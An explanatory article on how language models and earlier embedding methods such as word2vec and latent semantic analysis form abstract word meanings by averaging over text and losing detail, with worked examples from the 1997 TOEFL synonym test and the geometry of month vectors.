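# How language models form abstract concepts by averaging over text, and why they lose detail

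## What averaging and lost detail mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its knowledge of words comes from training on text, not from rules written by programmers. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes training on trillions of tokens, more language than a person hears in 200 lifetimes. A model trained on text alone encounters strawberries only through sentences that mention them, and each sentence contains much that has nothing to do with strawberries in general. Yet the trained model handles the word much as if it had a general notion of the fruit. The usual short explanation is that training averages over the mentions, so that what they share accumulates and the details peculiar to each cancel out. This is roughly right for the simplest models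 but needs several corrections for current ones.

### From text to vectors

To turn text into numbers that a network can compute with, software first cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Manning's *Working with text data*, a textbook chapter on preparing training text, covers a widely used method called byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, so a frequent word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Each token in the vocabulary then gets a vector, which is a list of initially random numbers.

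In training, a language model repeatedly guesses the next token. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for", giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The loss here is about 1.2 bits if the next token is "all" and about 3.6 bits if it is "that".

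The training program averages this loss over a batch of tokens and computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the average loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average, a procedure called gradient descent. The token vectors are also weights, so training moves them towards values that help predict upcoming text. These vectors are called embeddings, and they are points in a space where nearness is meant to reflect similarity.

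### The distributional hypothesis

The idea that guessing neighbouring words teaches something about meaning is an old one in linguistics. The distributional hypothesis holds that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments. In his example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" can replace each other in almost any sentence, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments. Harris took the difference in meaning to correspond roughly, but not one to one, to the difference in environments.

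The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote it in 1957. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) points out that Firth had a broader idea of context than Harris did. For Firth, a word's context included the situation in which it was spoken, with the people and objects present. A model trained only on text uses Harris's narrower kind of context.

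*Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the narrower version with a reader who has never seen the word "ongchoi." The reader finds it sautéed with garlic, served over rice, and described as having leaves. Spinach and chard appear in similar contexts, so ongchoi is probably a leafy green. A computer can make the same kind of inference by counting nearby words. The table shows how often three context words appear within a few words of three other words in Wikipedia.

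| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products (the dot product) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For "cherry" and "information", the dot product is 442×5 + 8×3,982 + 2×3,325 = 40,716, the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, and the cosine is 0.018. For "digital" and "information", the cosine is 0.996. Dividing by length keeps frequent words, which have long vectors, from looking similar to everything. It also means that totals and averages give the same cosine, because a row of counts is the average of the word's contexts multiplied by the number of mentions, which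 changes the vector's length but not its direction.

Cosine has known faults as a measure of meaning. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) traces one to the fact that training can determine the dot products of learned embeddings without determining their angles. For instance, if a model multiplies word vectors by context vectors, doubling one coordinate in all the word vectors and halving it in all the context vectors leaves every product unchanged but changes the angles between the word vectors. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that in BERT, an earlier language model, cosine understates the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgement.

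People also know more about a word than which words it appears with. In *Words and Worlds Both*, Vinaya, Trott and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers whether a thing has a given property and compared the responses with the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two words' embeddings. The distance averaged 0.80 for true pairs and 0.92 for false ones, but "sunglasses" and "dark", a true pair, were 1.05 apart. A second distance, based on people's ratings of how they see, hear, touch or handle things, explained variation in response times and brain activity that the text-based distance did not, and vice versa.

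### Why an average abstracts

Suppose each mention of a word carries a number that is the sum of a shared part, 0.3, and a part specific to that mention. Suppose also that the specific parts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single mention is nearly useless for estimating the shared part, because its specific part is typically about three times as large. The average of n mentions is 0.3 plus an error, the average of the n specific parts, whose typical size is 1/√n. The typical error is 0.1 after 100 mentions and 0.01 after 10,000, by which point the shared part is thirty times as large as the error. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of such numbers, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

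The result is an abstraction that keeps what the instances have in common and drops the rest, so nobody could reconstruct a particular mention from it.

Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent. If all the texts share an error of 0.2, the average settles at 0.5 instead of the true 0.3, however much text is added. Even if any two peculiarities correlate at just 0.01, the error of the average never falls below 0.1, however many mentions go into it. Real text has shared errors of this kind. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of training text, and that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with men. Writers also tend to leave out what every reader already knows. A thousand copies of one web page are one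 mention counted a thousand times, which is a reason to remove duplicates before training.

An average is also misleading when a word's mentions have too little in common. "Mouse" can mean a rodent or a computer device. If +1 represents each mention of the rodent and −1 each mention of the device, and the two are equally common, the average is 0, which describes neither meaning.

### In what sense training averages

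The program word2vec, from 2013, comes close to literal averaging. When it processes "apricot jam", it adds a small multiple of the vector for "jam" to the vector for "apricot", and subtracts small multiples of the vectors for a few randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". At the end of training, the vector for "apricot" equals its random starting point plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, minus a weighted sum of the random words' vectors. The multiple of the "jam" vector added each time shrinks towards zero as the predicted probability of "jam" near "apricot" approaches 1, so a late mention can count for much less than an early one. The neighbours' vectors also change during training.

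For neural networks in general, Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that the averaging happens in the updates. Take two training examples, a and b. The gradient of each has a part that helps only that example and a part that helps both. Their sum is

g = g_a + 2g_ab + g_b,

where g_a and g_b are the private parts and g_ab the common one. The common direction gets twice the push. With 100 gradients of equal length the contrast is larger: if all of them agree, the sum is 100 times as long as one gradient, and if they are mutually perpendicular it is only 10 times as long. These are the n and √n of the noisy mentions again. Updates that point in opposite directions cancel; unrelated ones merely fail to reinforce each other. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) turns the degree of agreement into a measure that equals 1 when every example has the same gradient.

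Chatterjee tested the idea on a small network that classifies 60,000 images of handwritten digits, after scrambling the labels of between 25% and 100% of them. Correctly labelled images resemble one another in ways that the network can use, so their gradients should agree and the network should learn them sooner, which it did. But it then learned the scrambled labels too, up to 100% accuracy on the training set. With a quarter or half of the labels scrambled, the mislabelled images became the main source of the gradient once the network had fitted the others. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects on these grounds that the intuition holds only at the very beginning of training, and that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the updates afterwards. This evidence suggests that averaging explains what a network learns first better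 than what it has learned by the end of training. The evidence comes from image classifiers, small ones in Chatterjee's case, so extending it to language models is an inference.

Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, depart further from an average. Word2vec ends with one fixed vector per word, whereas a transformer starts with a fixed vector for each token and recomputes it in each layer from the surrounding text. "Mouse" therefore gets a different vector beside "cheese" than beside "cursor". Training still pools updates over many mentions of the word, but it uses them to adjust the weights that compute these vectors. The weights can keep apart two senses that a single average would blend, so the resulting vectors need not be averages of the word's uses.

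### Memorising, generalising and compressing

A model generalises when it performs well on examples outside its training data, such as by sensibly continuing a new sentence about ongchoi. It memorises when it retains information about particular training examples that does not help with new ones from the same source, such as the digits of one person's telephone number. It overfits when fitting the training examples more closely makes it perform worse on new ones. Chatterjee's network trained on fully scrambled labels memorised without generalising, since it was perfect on the training images but no better than chance on new ones.

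The noisy mentions show why detail can make predictions worse. Suppose a system has to predict the number in the next mention. If it predicts the average of 100 earlier mentions, its expected squared error is 1.01, of which 1 comes from the new mention's peculiarity and 0.01 from the average. If it copies one stored mention, its expected squared error is 2, because the old mention's peculiarity is added to the new one's. Storing the detail does not cause this extra error. A system that stored all 100 mentions but predicted from their average would still have an expected squared error of 1.01, though it would use more storage.

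Replacing 100 numbers with their average is a form of lossy compression, which shortens a description but makes it impossible to fully recover the original. Conklin and colleagues give the familiar examples of MP3 files, which omit frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and JPEG files, which omit colour variations that people hardly notice.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a hidden word is equally likely to be "cherry", "strawberry", "digital" or "information". Identifying it takes 2 bits. Learning that the topic is fruit leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between topic and word is 1 bit. A representation that records only the topic loses the other bit. Whether that loss matters depends on the task. If the model has to predict whether "pie" comes next, and this depends only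 on the topic, losing the bit doesn't make the prediction worse. The principle of keeping only what predicts a chosen target is called the information bottleneck.

### Weights and activations

"Lost detail" in a language model can mean detail missing from its weights or from its activations. The weights are fixed once training ends, and they hold whatever the model retains of its training data. The activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. Jurafsky and Martin write that a prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

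The weights and activations can hold entirely different information. If a user types a telephone number into the prompt and asks for it back, the activations have to carry the digits, even though the weights never stored them. The weights may also hold a passage from the training data word for word while the activations represent a recipe. A model can therefore be vague about most of its training data but exact about the text in its prompt. Researchers do not always distinguish between the two kinds of storage. Conklin and colleagues write that models retain only the information in their training data that is relevant to the objective, but they estimate the mutual information between activations and the text passing through the network. Drawing conclusions about the weights from that estimate requires a further argument.

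### What "deliberately fuzzy" could mean

Calling language models deliberately fuzzy could mean that somebody designed the fuzziness in. Word2vec users choose to store 50 to 1,000 numbers for each word, whereas a table of counts would need a number for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that having fewer weights may help with generalisation, but they admit that the reasons are not fully understood.

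It could also mean that the training objective rewards losing detail, even though no one designed it to. Conklin and colleagues take this view. But the next-token loss doesn't penalize keeping detail, and a model that had memorized every sentence would score better on the training text than one that hadn't, so any reward for forgetting has to arise indirectly.

Alternatively, limited capacity could force the fuzziness. A network with a finite number of weights can store only a finite number of bits, so if the training data contain more than that, some information must be lost, whatever the training objective rewards.

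These explanations predict different results. If the loss occurs because the designer chose a narrow vector, a wider one should restore detail. If it occurs because the network has too little capacity, a larger network or less training text should restore detail. If the training objective causes it, even a network with spare capacity should lose the detail until the objective changes to one that requires it.

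## A 1997 synonym test in which fewer dimensions gave better meanings

The effect of choosing a narrow vector is easiest to see in latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early method for turning word counts into embeddings, because its users can change how many numbers they keep for each word and leave everything else the same. Deerwester and colleagues presented LSA in 1990 as a way to search documents. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, tried settings from two numbers per word to more than 30,000 and found that about 300 worked best for picking out synonyms. Current language models learn their vectors in other ways, so LSA is now mainly of historical interest.

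Landauer and Dumais wanted to explain how children learn so many words. They estimated that an American seventh-grader learns 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly from reading. Yet when researchers tested children before and after they read a text, the children had learned only about one word per 20 paragraphs. At that rate, a child who reads 50 paragraphs a day would learn 2.5 words a day. Landauer and Dumais proposed that each passage also teaches a reader a little about many words that are not in it. Plato, who also asked how people know more than their experience seems to teach them, had supposed that they are born with most of what they know.

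### Three houses on a road

Landauer and Dumais illustrate how a restriction can improve an estimate by imagining two people on the telephone. Jack estimates from a hilltop that house A is 5 units from both house B and house C, and that B and C are 8 apart. Jill can draw a triangle with these sides. Then Jack mentions that the houses all stand on one straight road. The longest distance must therefore equal the sum of the other two, but 5 + 5 is not 8, so Jack must have misjudged something. Jill revises the distances to 4.5, 4.5 and 9, which fit on a line. She now uses all three of Jack's estimates to set each distance. If the road had been curved, forcing the houses onto a straight line would have added error.

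In LSA, words take the place of the houses, and the number of passages two words share gives a noisy estimate of how close they are. That number may be zero for different reasons. "Semantic" and "carburetor" are unrelated. "Overweight" and "corpulent" mean nearly the same thing, so a writer tends to use only one of them. "Gears" and "brakes" belong to different aspects of the same object, but both words appear with "cars", and a method that has to fit all the words into a limited number of dimensions can use that.

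### From an encyclopedia to a table

Landauer and Dumais took 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, using up to the first 2,000 characters of each of its 30,473 articles. These passages averaged 151 words. They built a table with a column for each passage and a row for each of the 60,768 words that occurred in at least two passages. Each cell held the number of times the word occurred in the passage. The table did not record the order of words within a passage.

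They then replaced each count with

ln(1 + count) / (entropy of the word).

The logarithm makes repetition count for less. One mention gives 0.69 and three give 1.39, only twice as much. The entropy measures how evenly a word spreads over the passages, and equals −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the word's mentions in each passage. A word with one mention in each of two passages has an entropy of 1 bit, and a word with one mention in each of 1,024 passages has 10 bits, so a mention of the widespread word gets a tenth of the weight. Dividing a word's whole row by its entropy doesn't change the cosines between words, but it affects how much each word influences the choice of dimensions.

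Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes that choice. It rewrites the table X as a product of three tables,

X = W S C′,

where C′ contains a set of mutually perpendicular patterns over the passages, W gives the share of each word in each pattern, and S lists the strengths of the patterns, called singular values. With all the patterns, the product reproduces the table exactly. If one keeps only the k strongest, the product is the best approximation to the table that k patterns allow, in the sense that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Each word then has a vector of k numbers.

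### Gears and brakes

This table has only six words and four passages and leaves out the weighting, so it is small enough to work through by hand. The middle column shows how often each word appears in passages 1 to 4, and the last column shows the row that SVD rebuilds from the two strongest patterns.

| Word | Original row | Rebuilt from two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| cars | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
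| gears | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| brakes | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| verb | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| noun | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| tense | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

In the original table, gears and brakes share no passage, so their dot product and cosine are both 0. One pattern in the table is "passages 1 and 2 together", or (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Its dot products with the rows are 1.41 for cars and 0.71 each for gears and brakes. Their squares add up to 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, so the singular value is √3, or 1.73. Another pattern is "passage 1 as opposed to passage 2", or (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. Here the dot products are 0 for cars, 0.71 for gears and −0.71 for brakes, so the singular value is 1. Passages 3 and 4 give the same two singular values for the grammar words.

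Keeping two dimensions therefore keeps "cars in general" and "grammar in general" and drops both contrasts. Gears and brakes now have identical rows, so their cosine is 1, while the cosine of gears and noun is still 0. The row for gears now shows half a mention in passage 2, where the word never occurred. Dropping the contrast between gears and brakes created this indirect association and also removed the only information in the table that distinguished the two words.

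Averaging the contexts of each word separately would not have done this, because gears appears only in passage 1 and brakes only in passage 2. LSA also pools evidence across words, and in this table that evidence comes from the row for cars. Without that row, the shared pattern and the contrast would both have a singular value of 1, and there would be no basis for dropping the contrast rather than the shared pattern.

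There can also be too few dimensions. In one dimension, all the vectors lie on a single line, so the cosine between any two nonzero word vectors is 1 or −1, and it can't show that two words are unrelated.

Landauer and Dumais give a less tidy example with the titles of nine technical memos, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory, a branch of mathematics. The words "human" and "user" never share a title, but truncation to two dimensions raises the correlation between their rows from −0.38 to 0.94. The correlation between "human" and "minors", a term from graph theory, falls from −0.29 to −0.83. In the title "Graph minors: A survey", the missing word "trees" gets an estimated count of 0.66, while "survey", which is in the title but fits both topics, drops from 1 to 0.42.

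### The synonym test

The test consisted of 80 retired questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which many foreign applicants to American colleges take. In each question, the test-taker sees a word and chooses which of four alternatives is closest in meaning. For LSA's answer, Landauer and Dumais used the alternative whose vector had the highest cosine with the given word's vector. Six questions included a necessary word that wasn't in the encyclopedia, and they scored each as a quarter of a correct answer.

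With about 300 dimensions, LSA answered 51.5 of the 80 questions correctly, or 64.4%. Guessing would give 25%, so the score corrected for guessing is (64.4 − 25)/75, or 52.5%. A large sample of college applicants from countries where English is not the main language had averaged 51.6 correct answers. LSA's errors were also similar to the students' errors. On an average question, the cosines of the three wrong alternatives correlated at 0.44 with how often the students chose them.

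The corrected score was only 13% with two or three dimensions, and 16% when the rows of the complete weighted table were used without reduction. That is about 28 and 30 correct answers out of 80, when guessing would give 20. Corrected scores were 45% to 53% over a fairly broad region around 300 dimensions, with an unexplained dip at 200. The computers of the time could not handle settings between 1,050 dimensions and the complete table.

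The complete table gave far worse answers than the 300-dimensional vectors, even though it contains everything they contain and much more. As with the noisy mentions, the harm comes from comparing words on all the dimensions, not from storing the detail. In such a comparison, thousands of chance differences due to who happened to write which article outweigh what the words have in common.

### Learning from passages that lack the word

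To separate direct from indirect learning, Landauer and Dumais replaced each test word with a nonsense word in some of its passages. The nonsense word then had a known number of mentions in natural surroundings, between 2 and 22 on average in the different conditions. They also varied the total number of passages from 2,500 to 30,473. In place of the number of correct answers they used a finer score, z, which is the cosine with the correct alternative minus the average cosine with the three wrong ones, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong ones. The results closely followed the formula

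z = 0.128 × log(0.076 T) × log(31.9 S),

where T is the total number of passages, S is the number that contain the word, and the logarithms are to base 10.

For a word that has occurred in two out of 25,000 passages, z is 0.75809. One more passage containing the word raises z to 0.83, while one without it raises z only to 0.75810. But a five-million-word sample of schoolchildren's reading contains more than 11,000 words that occur just twice, and almost all of them receive this tiny gain from every passage. Together, these gains add about 0.08 of a word to the number a reader would get right on a test of the whole vocabulary.

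Landauer and Dumais summed such gains over words of all frequencies for a simulated seventh-grader. Reading a 70-word paragraph added 0.05 words to the student's vocabulary directly, through the words in the paragraph, and 0.15 indirectly, through words that were not in it. At 50 paragraphs a day, the student would learn about 10 new words a day, close to the rate for children, with three quarters of the learning indirect. The indirect learning depends entirely on the truncation, because in the complete table a passage that contains neither of two words adds a zero to both rows and leaves their cosine unchanged.

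This estimate is less secure than the test score because it relies on a formula that was fitted to 80 questions and then applied to every word in English. It also depends on 151-word encyclopedia passages being equivalent to paragraphs from children's books, though cutting the passages to 73 words on average made little difference to the test result. Finally, the estimate concerns what a reader could extract from text, and Landauer and Dumais offered only a conjecture about whether children extract it in this way.

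### What the vectors confuse

Real LSA vectors have the same weakness as the rebuilt rows for gears and brakes. In *Learning Human-like Knowledge by Singular Value Decomposition*, Landauer, Laham and Foltz compared pairs from a dictionary of synonyms and antonyms. The average cosine was 0.17 for synonyms, 0.18 for antonyms and 0.01 for unrelated words. Words with opposite meanings occur in passages on the same subjects, and the cosine measures little besides that shared subject. The vectors still contained the contrast, however. Using lists of related words from a thesaurus, Landauer and his colleagues could extract a dimension that separated the two words in an antonym pair, which they could not do for synonyms.

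LSA gives each word one vector, which Landauer and Dumais describe as a frequency-weighted average of the word's uses, so some of a word's meanings can be nearly lost. The vector for "fly" had cosines of 0.69 with "insect" and 0.53 with "airplane" but only 0.02 with "ball", so almost none of the baseball meaning remained. Averaging the vectors for the words in "The player caught the high fly to left field" partly restored that meaning, giving a cosine of 0.37 with "ball" and 0.17 with "insect". LSA's word vectors correspond to a language model's weights. The sentence average corresponds to the model's activations, and it carried a meaning that the stored vector for "fly" almost entirely lacked.

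Some fine detail survived the compression. The vectors for the digits 1 to 9 lay in numerical order along the main dimension that separated them, and their positions were close to the logarithms of their values. People's response times follow a similar scale when they judge which of two digits is larger. But larger digits are less frequent in English text, so frequency may explain some of the order.

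### How much 80 questions can establish

A score of 64.4% on 80 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or 4 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 75%. The difference of about 22 questions between 300 dimensions and the complete table is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could easily produce the differences of about 5 questions in the region around 300 dimensions. The test is therefore much better evidence for a peak somewhere in the hundreds than for a peak at exactly 300. Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005), in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*, raised the same doubt about the many studies that used these questions, and built a test with thousands of questions from WordNet, an electronic database of word meanings.

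Landauer and Dumais chose the number of dimensions after seeing the scores, which favours whichever setting was lucky. They acknowledged that this takes some advantage of chance, but argued that no setting should be much better than the others unless something like their proposed mechanism is at work, and that they had fitted everything else to the encyclopedia rather than to the test. They also tested the rise and the fall separately. With the peak and the complete table left out, the score rose with the logarithm of the number of dimensions below 300 (r = 0.98) and fell with it above 300 (r = −0.86), both with p < 0.0002. These p-values are probably too small, because every point on the curve comes from the same 80 questions and the same text. Their reply is still a good defence of the curve's shape, but new questions would be better evidence for the exact score at the peak than any statistical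 test on the old ones.

Landauer and colleagues report that they replicated the TOEFL result with a similar amount of text from the Associated Press news agency, and that the best number of dimensions in their work was typically around 300. LSA trained on an introductory psychology textbook got about 60% on multiple-choice exams for psychology students, below the class averages but enough to pass.

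Landauer and colleagues also defended ignoring word order. LSA represented each student essay as the average of its word vectors and graded it by comparing it with essays that experts had already graded. In one set of essays, its grades correlated at 0.80 with the average of two human readers' grades, which correlated at 0.83 with each other. They concluded that word order either repeats what the choice of words already conveys or adds information that LSA makes up for in other ways. That may be true for grading essays by content, but it cannot be true in general, because LSA gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" exactly the same vector. They admit that LSA cannot extract anything that depends on syntax, including causal and logical relations.

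Methods that learn only from text can also score much higher than LSA did. *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, the Association for Computational Linguistics' list of results on the same 80 questions, includes a text-only method by Bullinaria and Levy that reached 100% in 2012. By then researchers had been using these questions to develop methods for 15 years, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it would have been in 1997.

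### Bias and variance

Later theory explains the rise and fall as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A vector with too few dimensions leaves out real structure (bias), while one with too many reproduces chance patterns in the particular text (variance). Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, worked this out for methods that factorise a table, including LSA and, in effect, word2vec.

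They suppose that there is a clean table, which unlimited text would reveal, and that the real text adds random noise to every cell. To measure the error of an embedding, they compare the dot products of all pairs of words with those that the clean table would give. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the dot products alone, so it does not count as an error. Suppose the clean table has n words and d dimensions, and an embedding keeps k of them and gives them all equal weight. Then the expected error is at most the square root of

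d − k + 2σ²(n − d)(1/λ₁² + … + 1/λₖ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and λ₁ to λₖ are the singular values of the dimensions kept. One more dimension with singular value λ reduces the bias part by 1 and adds 2σ²(n − d)/λ² to the variance part. By this bound it is worth keeping only if λ is greater than σ√(2(n − d)). With 10,000 words, 200 real dimensions and a noise of 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × √19,600, or 14. A dimension with a singular value of 10 is real in this case, but including it makes the embedding worse. If more text halves the noise, the threshold falls to 7 and the same dimension becomes worth having.

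Yin and Shen used the theory to predict the best number of dimensions for several methods on a standard text collection, and compared the predictions with word-test results. For the skip-gram version of word2vec they predicted 129 dimensions, and scores on three tests peaked at 56, 102 and 220. For GloVe, another embedding method, they predicted 719, and scores peaked at 220, 560 and 860. The best number therefore depends on the method and the task, and 300 is not the best choice in general.

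Having too many dimensions does the most damage when weak dimensions count as much as strong ones, and little damage when each counts in proportion to its strength. Skip-gram vectors with 10,000 dimensions still reached 80% to 90% of their best performance. This makes the 1997 result somewhat puzzling. Comparing rows of the complete table amounts to weighting each dimension by its strength, yet the corrected score fell to 16%. The two studies used different tables and tests, which may fully explain the difference.

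But besides removing noise, truncation may also bring synonyms together. Landauer and Dumais thought that synonyms may otherwise stay apart because writers choose one or the other, and more text would not change that. For Yin and Shen, the ideal embedding keeps every dimension of the clean table, so with enough text there would be no reason to drop any. If noise is the main reason to truncate, the best number of dimensions should grow steadily with the amount of text, but if writers' habits are the main reason, it should level off while real dimensions remain unused.

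Recent work supports the trade-off in other settings but also qualifies it. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, applies it to statistical predictions in which each category of a variable gets a vector. When several variables share a fixed number of dimensions, the paper's rule gives each variable a share proportional to the square root of its value for accuracy divided by the number of parameters it requires. In simulations, this worked better than dividing the dimensions equally, especially when there were few to share and the variables differed a lot. However, *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) reports that SVD and skip-gram embeddings gave stable groupings of American urban areas with anywhere from 10 to 200 dimensions. The paper's explanation is that extra dimensions have almost no effect once the underlying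 table is well estimated.

Yin and Shen assume that the noise is equally large in every cell, which is doubtful for word counts because common and rare words have very different sampling errors. *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise* (2026) shows that uneven noise can add bias to embeddings of networks, and that this bias is worst when the last dimension kept and the first one dropped have similar strength. A threshold based on the average noise could therefore be wrong.

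The division into strong dimensions and noise also appears in a transformer. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) examines the table of token vectors in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The table covers 50,257 tokens, with 768 dimensions each. A few of its singular values stand out, and the rest closely follow the distribution that random noise would produce. Removing the dimensions that look like noise would not necessarily improve GPT-2, because they could hold thousands of unrelated facts about individual tokens. A model that predicts the next word also needs many of the differences whose removal improves LSA's score on a synonym test.

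## Months, dates and cities recovered from word counts

Word vectors often form recognisable shapes along their strongest dimensions. In vectors computed from Wikipedia, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, years lie along a curve, and nearby US states have similar values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives these shapes from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The derivation also gives the order in which the vectors lose detail as their number of dimensions falls.

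### The table behind word2vec

Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that word2vec, which pulls neighbouring words together and pushes random ones apart, ends up close to a factorisation of one large table. This table has a row and a column for every word, and its entry for words i and j is

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that a pair of nearby words, drawn at random from the text, consists of i and j. Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the overall frequencies of the two words, so PᵢPⱼ is how often they would appear together by chance. The entry is 0 if they appear together exactly that often, 1/1.5, or 0.67, if they do so twice as often, and −2 if they never do. For words that appear together about as often as chance, the entry is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), called pointwise mutual information because its average over all pairs is the mutual information between nearby words.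 At twice the chance rate, the logarithm is 0.69.

The rows and columns of this table stand for the same words, so its patterns are eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. Coordinate μ of word i's vector is then

Wᵢμ = Φᵢμ √|Λμμ|,

where Φᵢμ is the word's entry in eigenvector μ and Λμμ is the eigenvalue. A vector of d numbers uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Choosing d therefore has the same effect as choosing the number of dimensions in LSA.

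Karkada and colleagues computed their vectors directly from this formula rather than by running word2vec. They used 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave closer pairs more weight.

### Why the months form a circle

Suppose that the table's entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same entry as October and December. Karkada and colleagues found that this is close to true in Wikipedia. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(k) for the entry of two months that are k apart. Now multiply the table by a cosine wave that completes n cycles in a year. For month m, the result is

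Σ C(k) cos(2πn(m + k)/12) = cos(2πnm/12) × Σ C(k) cos(2πnk/12),

where the sums run over all twelve intervals k. The right-hand side follows from the rule for the cosine of a sum. That rule also produces sine terms, but they cancel because C is the same k months forwards as k months back. What remains is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue.

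With n = 1, the cosine and sine give each month two coordinates. These place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The waves with n = 2 complete two cycles a year, so January and July get the same position. Higher values of n divide the year more finely.

How much each wave contributes depends on how quickly the association between months fades. In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially with the interval. If the whole year has length 2 and the association falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) over a distance σ, then for many evenly spaced dates the squared amplitude of wave n is

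aₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²).

If σ = 0.5, for example, which means a fall to 37% for every quarter of a year, the squared amplitudes of the first three frequencies are 0.29, 0.09 and 0.04. The single circle has by far the largest eigenvalue, so it remains when the vectors have few dimensions, and the faster waves are lost first.

The loss affects neighbouring dates far more than distant ones. Under the same formula, the first cosine and sine account for about three quarters of the squared distance between two dates six months apart, but less than 1% of it between consecutive days. Two dimensions are enough to separate summer from winter, but the difference between 3 March and 4 March is spread over many weak waves. Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction for individual dates by treating phrases such as "January 1" as single words, and the vectors for all 365 dates followed the predicted waves.

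The theory gets the relative sizes of the waves about right but usually not their absolute sizes. It assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but about half are in the real table. The vector for "May" is also pulled off the circle because "may" is a common verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the circle's axes. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the activations for "May" on its own are off the circle too. When "May" follows the words "The month of the year is", its activations move onto the circle as they pass through the layers. The context separates the month from the verb, which a single stored vector blends together, just as context picks out the baseball sense of "fly" in LSA.

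### Years and places

Years do not wrap around, so their waves complete fractional numbers of cycles and the vectors trace an open, rippled curve instead of a circle. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that co-occurrence around those years no longer depends only on the interval between years. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table in which the association between two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The table's leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map and look much like those of the Wikipedia vectors and of Gemma's activations.

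These waves also explain why a simple probe can read a date or a location from a vector. A weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate a straight line, and adding faster waves improves the approximation. In the theory, the squared error of the best probe falls in proportion to 1/r for dates and 1/√r for locations, where r is the number of dimensions available. Halving the squared error therefore takes about twice as many dimensions for dates and four times as many for locations.

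### Deleting what the text says about pairs of months

If the circle came only from texts that mention two months together, removing that evidence should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the co-occurrence table. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level, which makes the whole 12-by-12 block of entries zero. This is a slightly milder intervention, because deleting the sentences would also have removed the other words in them.

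With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the values that the researchers had deleted. According to the theory, vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the table would have reproduced the zeros too. The shorter vectors filled in the missing associations, as LSA did for "gears" and "brakes".

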